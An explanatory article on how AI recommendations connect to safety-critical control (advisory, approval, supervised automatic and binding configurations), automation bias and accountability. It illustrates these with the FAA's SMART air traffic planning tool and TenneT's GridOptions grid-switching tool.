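# Operator override and advisory use of AI recommendations in safety-critical control, and who is accountable

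## Ways to connect AI advice to a controlled process

Operators in control rooms, cockpits and drivers' cabs watch over power grids, air traffic, railways and large industrial plants, and correct the process when it drifts towards danger. Computers have long helped by collecting measurements and raising alarms. AI systems now also propose actions and in some places carry them out. The same software can show a suggestion on a screen, act only after the operator approves, act by itself while a person watches, or issue an instruction that the operator has a duty to obey. The choice of arrangement changes what the operator does and who is accountable for a wrong action.

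### One overloaded line, four configurations

When a transmission line carries more power than its limit allows, the excess current heats the conductors, which expand and sag. If the overload lasts, protective equipment disconnects the line, and its power shifts at once to neighbouring lines, which may also overload. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that such congestion can cause cascading failures and end in a large-scale blackout.

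The operator is a dispatcher at the company that runs the grid. She can ask power stations to change their output, which costs money, or she can open and close circuit breakers in a substation so that the current divides differently among the lines. There are very many possible combinations. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, engineers have little automated help in choosing one and mostly search by hand, using simulation tools to test ideas drawn from experience. Suppose an AI system searches instead and proposes opening one particular breaker, and the overloaded line can carry its excess current for fifteen minutes.

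In an *advisory configuration*, the proposal only appears on the dispatcher's screen. She decides whether to use it and operates the breaker herself. If she does nothing, the breaker stays closed and the line stays overloaded until the protection system trips it. Because waiting is also unsafe, a dispatcher who is short of time has a reason to take whatever advice is on the screen.

An *approval configuration* changes only the last step. The AI system prepares the command, and the control system executes it only once the dispatcher consents, perhaps with a single click. This saves her labour, but she may lose a chance to catch a problem, because finding the breaker and sending the command by hand would take her through the substation diagram, where she might notice that something is off.

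In a *supervised automatic configuration*, the AI system decides and acts, and the dispatcher can use an *override* to stop, reverse or replace what it is doing or about to do. If she does nothing, the breaker opens. Some systems announce the action and count down before executing it, while others act at once and report afterwards. Not every override restores the earlier state. She can close the breaker again in moments, but that will not restore a neighbouring line that has tripped in the meantime.

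*Binding advice* needs no connection between the AI system and the breaker. The operating company or a regulator writes a rule that requires the dispatcher to carry out the advice, except in stated cases such as danger to people working on the line. She operates the breaker, but the AI system's output and the rule have already determined what she does. If she does nothing, the line stays overloaded, as in the advisory case, and she has also broken the rule. Pilots work under such a rule when their collision-avoidance equipment commands a climb or a descent.

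Designers can add a *simulation check* to any of these configurations. Before the action takes effect, a computer runs it on a model of the grid and calculates whether it would break a limit. Suppose the overloaded line is at 110 per cent of its limit and a parallel line is at 70. In the model, opening the breaker brings them to 88 and 94 per cent, both within limits. Grid companies also want the grid to survive the loss of any single component, so the program removes each line from the model in turn and recalculates. If the loss of a third line would push the parallel line to 120 per cent, the proposal fails.

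A failed check can block the command or display a warning. Blocking protects the grid even when the dispatcher is looking elsewhere, whereas a warning works only if she reads it. Either way, the check catches only errors that its model can represent. If the AI system and the simulation both use the same outdated list of breaker positions, the check will miss the resulting errors. It will also miss the danger to a repair crew whose presence nobody entered.

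In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes that AI tools may need no formal qualification if someone verifies their outputs fully and independently. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the tool should undergo qualification in proportion to the risk. A simulation that uses the AI system's own data would hardly count as independent verification.

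### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers drew such distinctions long before machine learning. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which deals with undersea robot arms. Murky water and signal delays made it hard to steer an arm directly. One remedy was to let a computer run a short sequence, such as unscrewing a nut, while a person watched and could take over. Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible divisions of work between person and computer in ten levels. Later writers mostly use the wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases that wording and lists the closest configuration beside each level.

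| Level | What the computer does | Closest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Supervised automatic |
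| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Supervised automatic |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Supervised automatic, if the person keeps asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines | No dependable supervision |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | None |

The steps between levels are not equally large. If the dispatcher does not respond, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The scale has no place for binding advice, because its ten levels rank the computer's authority, and a duty to obey comes from the rulebook. A rule requiring the operator to comply makes a level 4 machine's suggestions nearly impossible to refuse, even though its software has not changed and it can still only suggest.

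A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. For the overloaded line, the first stage is acquiring information by measuring currents and breaker positions. The second is analysing that information, for example to forecast that the line will pass its limit within the hour. The third is selecting an action (which breaker to open), and the fourth is carrying it out.

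The early stages matter for oversight because software that gathers, filters and ranks the measurements also determines what the dispatcher sees when she judges its proposal. She may have full authority to refuse the proposal but no information that would give her a reason to. An automatic system that shows the raw readings could therefore be easier to correct than an advisory system that hides them.

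Leyli-abadi and colleagues use the stages to describe three ways of working in a control room. Under AI-assisted full human control, gathering and integrating information may be highly automated, and perhaps selecting a decision too, but only the operator carries out the action. In joint decision-making, the operator and the AI system can each observe, decide and act, so each must be able to tell what the other is doing. Under full AI-based control, the operator directs a set of autonomous functions and ideally does not intervene. If a fault occurs, the system must be able to fall back to lower automation and let the operator intervene in fine detail. They hold that no single division of tasks suits every setting, so one control room may well use several.

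EASA sorts AI systems on a shorter, four-level scale. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user or any link to a decision. Level 1, augmentation and assistance, covers systems that support a person's own information-gathering, analysis or decision-making. At Level 2, cooperation or collaboration, the system makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, advanced automation, the user has little or no part in real time.

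The guidance behind these levels is still changing. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 and calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". EASA states in the paper that it is not yet definitive guidance. EASA published the latest edition, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 for a consultation that ran until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that this edition extends the work to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent.

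A blogger's summary of the proposal, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes its sublevels. At Level 1A the system sharpens what a person perceives, and at 1B it helps them choose a decision or action. At 2A it helps the user pursue their own goal, while at 2B the human and the machine pursue a shared one. The person can override the system at any moment throughout Level 2. At 3A a person monitors the system from a distance and steps in when it raises an alert, and at 3B no person takes part. The proposal also allows for "delegated oversight", in which an independent technical system does the monitoring in place of a human.

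The advisory configuration corresponds to Level 1B and the supervised automatic configuration to Level 2. Approval falls between them because the person decides, as at Level 1, and the machine acts, as at Level 2. Level 3A calls for caution because, if the remote operator steps in only on an alert, nobody will catch an error that doesn't trigger one.

Researchers dispute how well any such ladder predicts what operators do. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that the existing models, which rest on theories of human information processing, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also agreed that the field should turn from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of real operating environments. The levels are useful for describing who holds which authority, but they are weak evidence that an operator at Level 2, for example, will catch a mistake.

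### Automation bias

One reason for doubt is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error, and both can occur in the same control room.

Suppose the sensor on one line fails and keeps sending its last normal value, so the AI system raises no alarm. On another screen, readings from both ends of the neighbouring lines show that power is going somewhere it should not, but the dispatcher does not look because she has come to assume that no alarm means no problem. She has made an *omission error*, which is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. Now suppose the AI system recommends opening a breaker, and she opens it even though the shift log in front of her records that the line meant to take over the load is out for maintenance. This is a *commission error*, in which a person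 follows wrong advice although other information contradicts it.

Both definitions apply only when the operator had access to better information. A dispatcher who follows wrong advice has not made a commission error if no other information available to her contradicted it. Experimental results differ on how often operators make these errors and on what reduces them. Distrust can also cause harm, since an operator who ignores good advice leaves the line overloaded.

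Operating companies often track the *acceptance rate*, the share of recommendations that operators accept. This rate alone does not show whether operators defer to the AI, because a rate of 98 per cent may mean that the advice is nearly always good or that operators accept it without reading it. The acceptance rate among wrong recommendations is a better measure, but someone has to establish afterwards which recommendations were wrong.

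### Who caused it, who explains, who pays

If the breaker opens, the parallel line trips and a town loses power, people will ask who was responsible. "Responsible" has at least three meanings.

*Causal contribution* is the factual question of which acts, omissions or components helped cause the outage. There can be several. The software ranked the wrong breaker first, a technician had not updated the grid model, the dispatcher clicked, and a manager had given her two control desks to watch instead of one. *Accountability* is the duty to explain and answer for the outcome to an employer, a regulator, a court or the public. The dispatcher may owe her supervisor an explanation of the click, while the operating company owes the regulator an explanation of the whole arrangement. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm.

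The party that causes a failure, the one that must answer for it and the one that must pay for it are often different. A company may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong, and a supplier whose software contributed to an outage may owe nothing under its contract. An AI system can help cause a failure, but it cannot answer to a regulator or pay a fine, so people or organisations must do both. As the system makes more of the decisions, it becomes less clear which ones. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation.

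### Three questions for any case

EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Whether the operator in a given case had real control depends on the answers to three questions.

To know that the machine is wrong, an operator needs information that doesn't come from its recommendation, in a form she can find and understand while she works. She also needs the training to recognise what that information means. A dispatcher can catch a bad proposal if she has raw line readings and an up-to-date maintenance log, but usually can't if she sees only a ranked list and a green tick.

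Could the operator act in time? The *intervention time* runs from the first sign of an error to the last moment at which an override still prevents harm. Within it the operator has to notice the sign, work out what is wrong, decide, and carry out the override:

time to notice + time to diagnose and decide + time to act ≤ intervention time

Suppose an automatic system opens the wrong breaker, the reading on the parallel line jumps at once, and the protection will trip that line after five minutes. The dispatcher has an override button, but she is busy with another alarm and takes two minutes to notice. She needs two more minutes to find the cause and choose a response, then a minute and a half to check and close the breaker. The total is five and a half minutes, so the line trips before she finishes. In the advisory configuration, the system would have shown her the mistaken recommendation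 before any breaker moved, and she could have examined it for as long as the original overload allowed.

To show who decided what, a record needs to include the data the AI system received, the software version, what the system proposed, the result of any simulation check, what was on the operator's screen, and what she did and when. The configurations leave different evidence. An approval system logs a click, which proves that the operator consented but not that she understood the proposal. Under binding advice, investigators also need the text of the rule then in force, because without it her decision will look free when it was not. In a supervised automatic system, the log looks the same whether the operator studied the action and agreed with it or had left the room, unless the designers require her to confirm that she has looked.

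## The FAA's SMART tool: advice that passes through several reviewers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States and also regulates aviation there. In September 2026 it began using an AI planning tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The tool only advises, and FAA staff in three places handle each recommendation before anyone acts on it, so in theory they have three chances to catch a mistake.

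### What the software does

Air traffic control involves two jobs. Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart, minute by minute, using radar and radio. Traffic managers look hours ahead and try to keep the number of aircraft reaching an airport or a stretch of sky within what the controllers there can handle, for example by changing routes or holding flights at the gate. SMART is a tool for traffic managers. Phillip Buckendorf, head of Air Space Intelligence, the Boston company that makes it, stressed this in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).

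The FAA's national traffic managers work at the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The FAA says it coordinates up to 50,000 flights a day. The information needed for that job has long been spread across separate systems. *MODERN SKIES* (2026), an FAA press release of 22 June, describes staff working from numerous screens and spreadsheets.

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. It uses them to forecast where demand will exceed capacity and to suggest other routes or departure times, and it updates these forecasts and suggestions throughout the day. SMART is part of a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, which the same company is building to replace the Command Center's old traffic-flow software.

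So the software gathers the information, analyses it and proposes an action, and people do the rest. A traffic manager who judges a proposal by looking at SMART's forecast is relying on the same software that made the proposal. *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, an FAA fact sheet, calls the tool a "planning layer" that works alongside the agency's existing systems, which suggests that managers can, for now, still compare a forecast with the older displays. That comparison will get harder once the new system replaces them.

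Airlines have used Flyways AI, a similar product from the same company, for some years. For *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, Rose (2026) visited Alaska Airlines, which adopted it in 2021 and credits it with saving roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. Its dispatchers, who plan and follow the airline's flights, can choose from the suggested routes or ignore them. They were sceptical at first but accepted the tool fairly quickly once they saw results. Those results are a sensible reason to trust the tool in general, but they don't help anyone spot the occasional bad suggestion. A dispatcher who has seen a long run of good suggestions may well check new ones less carefully.

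### One reroute, from Washington to the local facility

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford has described a storm that moved faster than the agency's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport in Washington had to divert. He thinks SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners find routes around it. Suppose a similar storm is building, and SMART proposes a more southerly route for twelve Washington-bound flights that haven't taken off yet.

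The proposal first reaches FAA specialists at the SMART centre in Washington. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, reports that they review the data and send recommendations to the Command Center. They can also drop a proposal, in which case nobody further along the chain sees it.

The Command Center in Warrenton passes the recommendation to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace. It is unclear from public accounts how much its staff check the recommendation first. They might check the reroute against everything else they have planned for the afternoon, or they might mostly relay it.

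Managers at the local facility then decide whether to act. They know things that may be missing from the data, such as an unreliable radio frequency. If they accept, the twelve flights take the southern route, and the controllers along the way keep them apart as they would any other traffic. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, describes the same sequence and division of responsibility.

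If anyone along the chain does nothing, the flights keep their original route. This prevents a bad proposal from taking effect unexamined. Delay can also hurt a good proposal, because each handover takes time while the storm keeps moving. If the three stages take ten minutes each, some of the twelve flights may have left before the local manager approves the change.

Bedford has also described a different use. According to MeriTalk, he told a House hearing on 1 December that the FAA was validating SMART with airlines, to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. In that case, the airline would choose before the FAA's local managers had anything to decide. Both accounts can be true, but then who reviews a recommendation depends on how SMART is used, and "every recommendation is reviewed" means different things in the two cases.

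### From three airports to 22 centres in fifty days

The FAA announced the contract with Air Space Intelligence on 22 June 2026. It runs for 12 years, is worth $875 million and covers both SMART and the larger traffic-flow system. Limited use of SMART began on 21 September with flights at three airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. The agency planned a 90-day evaluation, which would have ended on 20 December.

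On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the agency to pause. Their letter, which Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026) published, set a deadline of 19 October for answers about testing, training and oversight. Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the project.

On 10 November, 50 days into the evaluation, the FAA went ahead and extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 air route traffic control centres, the facilities that handle high-altitude traffic between airports. Pope and Ryan both note that the agency did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training in its announcement.

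A second letter followed on 24 November from 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee. They objected to the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, and cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. They wanted a reply by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond directly to the lawmakers.

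At the hearing on 1 December, Bedford said the agency had expanded SMART because people in the industry had asked to try it on routes outside the capital region. Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks showed it was ready. Bedford answered that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the effort and kept the software separate from controllers' systems, but he did not name a specific benchmark.

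There is a reasonable case for testing a planning tool on more routes, since three airports in one autumn can't cover every kind of weather or congestion. But the decision to expand came before the trial, when it would normally come after. Without a benchmark set in advance, it is hard to see what result on day 90 would have counted as failure.

### What 180 rerouted flights can show

When the FAA announced the expansion on 10 November, it also released early results, which Ryan reports. Staff had by then used SMART to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The savings totaled 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons. The 180 flights were spread over 50 days, an average of between three and four a day.

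These numbers cover only the recommendations that led to a reroute. The FAA did not say how many reroutes SMART proposed, how many each group of reviewers turned down, or how many turned out to be wrong. If staff used 180 reroutes, for example, the acceptance rate would be 90 per cent if SMART had proposed 200 but 9 per cent if it had proposed 2,000. Even an acceptance rate would not by itself show whether staff had caught the bad recommendations.

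The averages also depend on an estimate of how long each rerouted flight would have taken on its original route. If that estimate came from SMART's own forecast, the averages evaluate the software using its own output. A flight that saves ten minutes may also delay another flight in the airspace it moves into. An average over 180 rerouted flights would miss delays to aircraft that stayed on their planned routes.

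As of early December, the FAA does not appear to have published an acceptance rate, a safety assessment or a benchmark for success. On 9 October the lawmakers had requested the safety assessment and the benchmarks for the 90-day evaluation, and had asked how the agency tracks whether staff accept or override recommendations. They also asked whether it had completed and signed a Safety Risk Management Document, its formal record of hazards and planned controls, and how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data. The FAA may have good answers on file, and may have sent some privately, but outsiders can't use unpublished answers to judge the tool.

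### The FAA's case and its critics

The FAA argues that SMART is too far removed from live air traffic control to endanger aircraft. The software operates separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, people review its proposals, and controllers keep their authority over separation. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". Dave Riley, a retired controller interviewed in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), played down fears of the tool going rogue for the same reason. He also doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers.

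This argument is mostly persuasive about collisions. SMART can't turn an aircraft, and a controller who sees two converging will separate them whatever any planner intended. The argument is weaker on workload. If the twelve rerouted flights enter airspace that is already near its limit, the controller there has to handle them without having had any say in the plan. The FAA claims in its fact sheet that SMART helps controllers keep aircraft apart. If its plans can affect controllers' work in that way, a bad plan can make the work harder even when the computers are kept separate.

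The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has taken a narrower position than some of SMART's critics in Congress. It said at the launch that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not speak to its effect on the workforce. The organisation best placed to say what a bad reroute is like for a controller had therefore not examined the tool, though others may have tested it.

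Larsen made a similar point at the December hearing. He argued that if SMART left controllers' procedures unchanged, the aviation unions should be confirming it, but "we are hearing the opposite". In their October letter, the lawmakers said several sources had told them that some frontline workers learned of the rollout only days in advance or not at all. They also raised concerns about automation bias, especially among overworked staff. One of them, Don Beyer of Virginia, had called on launch day for an immediate halt. Wilkinson (2026), in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries, but he still signed the letter.

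In their request for an audit, the lawmakers also warned that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually means a language model producing fluent false statements. A forecasting model fails in other ways, such as making confident predictions from weather unlike any in its training data. The lawmakers asked which models SMART uses, and until the FAA answers, nobody outside the agency can tell which kind of error reviewers should look for.

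Airlines have mostly supported the project, and their trade association, Airlines for America, called it one of the FAA's boldest initiatives in decades. But a few days before the launch, airlines could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. A local FAA manager may be free to refuse a recommendation, but if airlines can't opt out, any recommendation the manager accepts is an instruction to them rather than advice.

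### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA halted departures across the country. The trouble started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, when radio and radar connections became unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centres, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. By the FAA's count, operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. Many people wondered about SMART. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters that evening that officials were looking into a possible connection, according to Carr, in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?*

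The evidence since then points to the FAA's telecommunications network, which carries radio and radar data. The contractor L3Harris was replacing an old copper line with fibre at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. According to the FAA's account in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, data then flooded the network, and older equipment became unstable under 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking the El Dorado site and another in Amarillo, Texas.

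Air Space Intelligence denied any involvement on the day. Bedford said on 14 November that there was no evidence of an AI-related issue (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). The FAA later ruled out SMART, reasoning that the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

The FAA and the developer have an interest in that conclusion, but L3Harris does not. It faced blame for a national shutdown and had good reason to blame another company's new software, but it didn't. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) describes a statement of 30 November in which L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said the switch from copper to fibre had made worse. No public evidence connects SMART to the failure, and the router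 explanation accounts for it without SMART. Still, none of these accounts comes from an independent investigator. Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network only on 2 December.

By then the companies and the agency disagreed about who had done what. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) collects the competing versions. Bedford told Congress of "a bad installation", in which a technician pressed on despite difficulties, unaware of a defect in the main fibre line. L3Harris said it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had received no such request. Duffy accused L3Harris of withholding network logs, and the company replied that FAA officials had had access since the day after the failure. These disputes concerned a physical fault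 at a known place and time, and a poor reroute would leave less evidence.

### Three checks, or one check and two signatures

More reviewers help only if they can catch different mistakes. Take 1,000 bad recommendations, and suppose that each of the three groups, working from scratch, would catch 70 per cent of them. If their checks are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

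or 27 recommendations. Now suppose that the Command Center and the local managers assume that Washington has already done the checking, and each catches only 10 per cent of what reaches them. The share becomes

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243,

so 243 get through. The Washington specialists alone would have missed 300. Two more layers of review have achieved very little, though the paperwork would list three approvals in both cases.

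Shared data causes a separate problem that more careful review can't fix. If 200 of the 1,000 bad recommendations rest on a faulty weather feed that all three groups rely on, all 200 get through. Independent checks on the other 800 miss about 22, so about 222 get through in total. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for SMART.

The groups' reviews are more likely to be independent because the groups work in different places and know different things, and because local managers have a motive to refuse a plan that would overload their own controllers. But a local manager may not notice that a reroute relieves her airspace by overloading the neighbouring centre's. Perhaps only the Command Center would notice, and then the three reviews would provide only one check against that kind of error.

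Other features encourage reviewers to rely on the tool. A recommendation reaches a local manager with the apparent backing of specialists in Washington and colleagues in Warrenton, so rejecting it means disagreeing with them as well as with the tool's output. The manager may also have had little training on the tool, if the lawmakers' sources are right. The expansion has probably put more pressure on the SMART team too. The team works from a single location near Washington, as Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* notes, and it now handles proposals for the whole country. Unless the FAA has added staff or limited the number of proposals, the specialists have less time for each one.

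iAfrica's *FAA's New AI Air Traffic Tool Faces Scrutiny After US Ground Stop* quotes Mike O'Donnell, a former FAA official, who wants clear ways to verify the tool's output. One way to provide this would be for Washington to check the input data, Warrenton the effects on neighbouring airspace, and the local facility its own capacity. The FAA's public descriptions list who handles a recommendation and in what order, but they don't divide the checks this way. The fact sheet and the June press release also don't mention a separate simulation of each proposal before staff use it.

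### Who would answer for a bad reroute

Suppose the storm turns south and the twelve flights fly into it. Several divert, and two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow while an overloaded controller finds room for the rest. Representative April McClain Delaney, who helped lead the October letter, asked the FAA to "explain who is accountable when something goes wrong".

By the FAA's description, local managers made the decision, so they would have to explain it to their employer. They could fairly reply that they had relied on a forecast they could not test and had received through two other offices. The specialists in Washington could say that they only made a recommendation. Air Space Intelligence would answer to the FAA under its contract, and Buckendorf has given the company's position on who decides, saying of the human users that "they are the decider, they are the judge".

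The controller is the most exposed to blame, because controllers are responsible for separation and an inquiry into the two aircraft would naturally start with them. Yet the controller was the only person involved who had no chance to accept or reject the reroute. An inquiry that stopped there would miss most of what had gone wrong.

The FAA as a whole would find it hard to avoid responsibility, since it chose the tool, designed the chain and employs everyone in it. But it is also the aviation regulator, so scrutiny has to come from outside the agency. The lawmakers asked who would provide independent oversight, and whether that would include a review by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, after an incident.

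Any such review would depend on the records. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA logs accepted and overridden recommendations in its National Traffic Management Log or a similar system. They also asked whether controllers and traffic management specialists can override a recommendation after local leadership has accepted it, and how the FAA documents such overrides. If the log recorded only the final acceptance, it would identify the local manager who accepted the reroute but omit what reviewers in Washington and Warrenton did or failed to do before it reached her.

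## TenneT's GridOptions tool: a choice of actions, each simulated first

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe its GridOptions tool as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. Like the FAA's SMART, GridOptions only advises. It leaves every switching action to the operator, unlike Swissgrid's automatic tool. Operators see a table of alternative plans instead of a single proposal, each already tested in simulation. This design should make a bad plan easier to catch, provided that the simulation can represent the plan's flaw and operators look beyond the simulated result.

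### Congestion and the switches that relieve it

In the Netherlands, grid congestion has led to refusals of new connections, postponed maintenance and higher spending on redispatch (paying power stations to change their output). TenneT first applied GridOptions to part of its 110-kilovolt grid where land is cheap and solar developers have asked for many new connections. Operators there face unfamiliar flow patterns and have to intervene more often.

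Switching is cheaper, but Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024) call it largely unexploited in *GridOptions Tool*. Most switching happens at busbars. According to the energy institute IENE (2021), a busbar is a junction in a substation that connects lines, cables and transformers, and a busbar coupler can link several busbars. When the coupler is closed, power passes freely between all the lines. When an operator opens it, the substation splits into two separate junctions, and power that used to cross between them has to take another route, which has spare capacity if the operator chose well.

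Opening a coupler, the kind of action GridOptions proposes, can do great damage if done badly. On 8 January 2021 a coupler at Ernestinovo in Croatia tripped because too much current was flowing through it. The power shifted to neighbouring lines and overloaded them, and the grid of continental Europe soon split in two. No operator had chosen to open the coupler, but its tripping was the initial event, according to ENTSO-E's *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), a preliminary account by the association of European transmission companies.

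### From hundreds of thousands of layouts to about 25 plans

TenneT's operators check on the evening before each day whether the grid will stay within its limits, and GridOptions supports them at that point. They can wait about an hour for an answer. The first version covers nine substations and opens at most three couplers at a time, which still leaves a lot of layouts. Suppose that each substation could be split in 20 ways. There are 36 ways to pick two of the nine substations and 84 ways to pick three, so the number of layouts would be

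1 + (9 × 20) + (36 × 20²) + (84 × 20³) = 686,581.

Each layout needs a separate calculation for every hour of the day, and further ones for every possible outage.

These calculations are *load flows*. A load flow works out how much power each line would carry, given what every generator feeds in and every customer draws. GridOptions starts with a fast approximation called DC load flow, which ignores losses and treats the voltage as equal everywhere. The flow on a line then depends on two quantities:

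flow = difference in voltage angle between the two ends ÷ reactance of the line

The voltage angle is how far the alternating current's wave at one end of a line runs ahead of the wave at the other, and reactance is the line's opposition to alternating current. Because the equations are linear, the program can update the flows after an outage or a busbar split without solving everything again.

The program then drops layouts that would break a limit. From the rest, it picks the layout that stays within limits for the longest stretch of the day. It moves to the hour with the fewest layouts so far and repeats the process until every hour has enough candidates. This step, which Viebahn and colleagues named after the game Tetris, favours layouts that operators can leave unchanged for hours.

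A plan, or "strategy", sets the grid's layout for each time of the day. Good plans keep loading low, in normal operation and after an outage. They also change the grid at few moments, throw few switches each time and leave few couplers open. These aims conflict, so the program draws many random sets of weights for them and, for each set, finds the plans with the lowest weighted total. It treats this as a shortest-path problem, as a route planner does.

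An invented example shows why the weights matter. Layout A loads the busiest line to 70, 98 and 70 per cent of its limit in the morning, at midday and in the evening. Layout B loads it to 85, 80 and 85 per cent. Keeping A all day scores 70 + 98 + 70 = 238 points. Using B only at midday lowers the loading total to 220 but adds a penalty for each of the two changes. If the penalty is 5 points, the total is 230 and the program switches. If it is 12, the total is 244 and the program keeps A. Both plans are defensible, and the better one depends on how much the operator wants to avoid switching.

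This produces far more plans than anyone could read, and many are nearly identical. The program groups them by the substations they use and takes a few from each group, including the best on each aim and the best on average. Usually 20 to 30 remain. Without the grouping, the operator might see 25 versions of one plan, and none would help if a switch at the substation they all depend on was out of order.

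PowerFactory, the commercial simulator that TenneT also uses in operations, then runs a full AC load flow on each remaining plan. This slower calculation includes the voltages and losses that the DC version leaves out. The results go to the operator's dashboard.

The first version of GridOptions, as published, contains no trained model. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up, so "AI" here means automated search. This helps with accountability because an engineer can rerun the search and find out why it produced a particular plan.

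In the first deployment, the simulator tests a fixed shortlist of plans against each new day's forecast, while the search for new plans runs separately on past days. Running the whole search every evening took too long, and operators would have had to understand a new set of plans each day. TenneT updates the shortlist about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators, so they can question a plan when no line is about to overload. But an unusual day may need a layout that isn't on the list.

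Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. They also found an improvement over the plans that operators often consider, but did not publish the comparison.

### Evidence in place of a yes-or-no question

The default plan on the dashboard keeps every coupler closed all day, and operators prefer it whenever it works. For each plan, the table lists the highest loading in every hour, both with everything in service and after an outage. It also lists how many substations to switch and how many couplers to open. Yellow and red mark the hours above warning thresholds. An operator can open any plan to see the loading of individual lines or a drawing of each substation with its switches in their new positions.

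Leyli-abadi and colleagues class this as "evaluative AI", in which the program gives evidence for and against a range of options and the operator weighs it. They argue that this draws on the operator's expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, because an operator who gets a single recommendation and has no time to work out an alternative can only accept it or do without help. With a table of options, she can reject one plan and still use another. One plan might cut the worst loading to 88 per cent but require switching at three substations, while another leaves it at 97 per cent for an hour and requires switching at one. If she knows that a crew is running late at one of the three, the second plan may be better.

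Still, the operator compares only plans the program selected, and all the evidence comes from the same calculation. If the forecast omits a large solar park, every row in the table is wrong, and comparing rows won't reveal the error. Operators also have time to read a couple of dozen rows the evening before, but not after a line has tripped.

### What eight senior operators could show

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who were using it at TenneT at the time. The operators took part one at a time in the control room. Each filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding particular information on the dashboard. The researchers scored each task as done alone, done with help or failed.

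| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |

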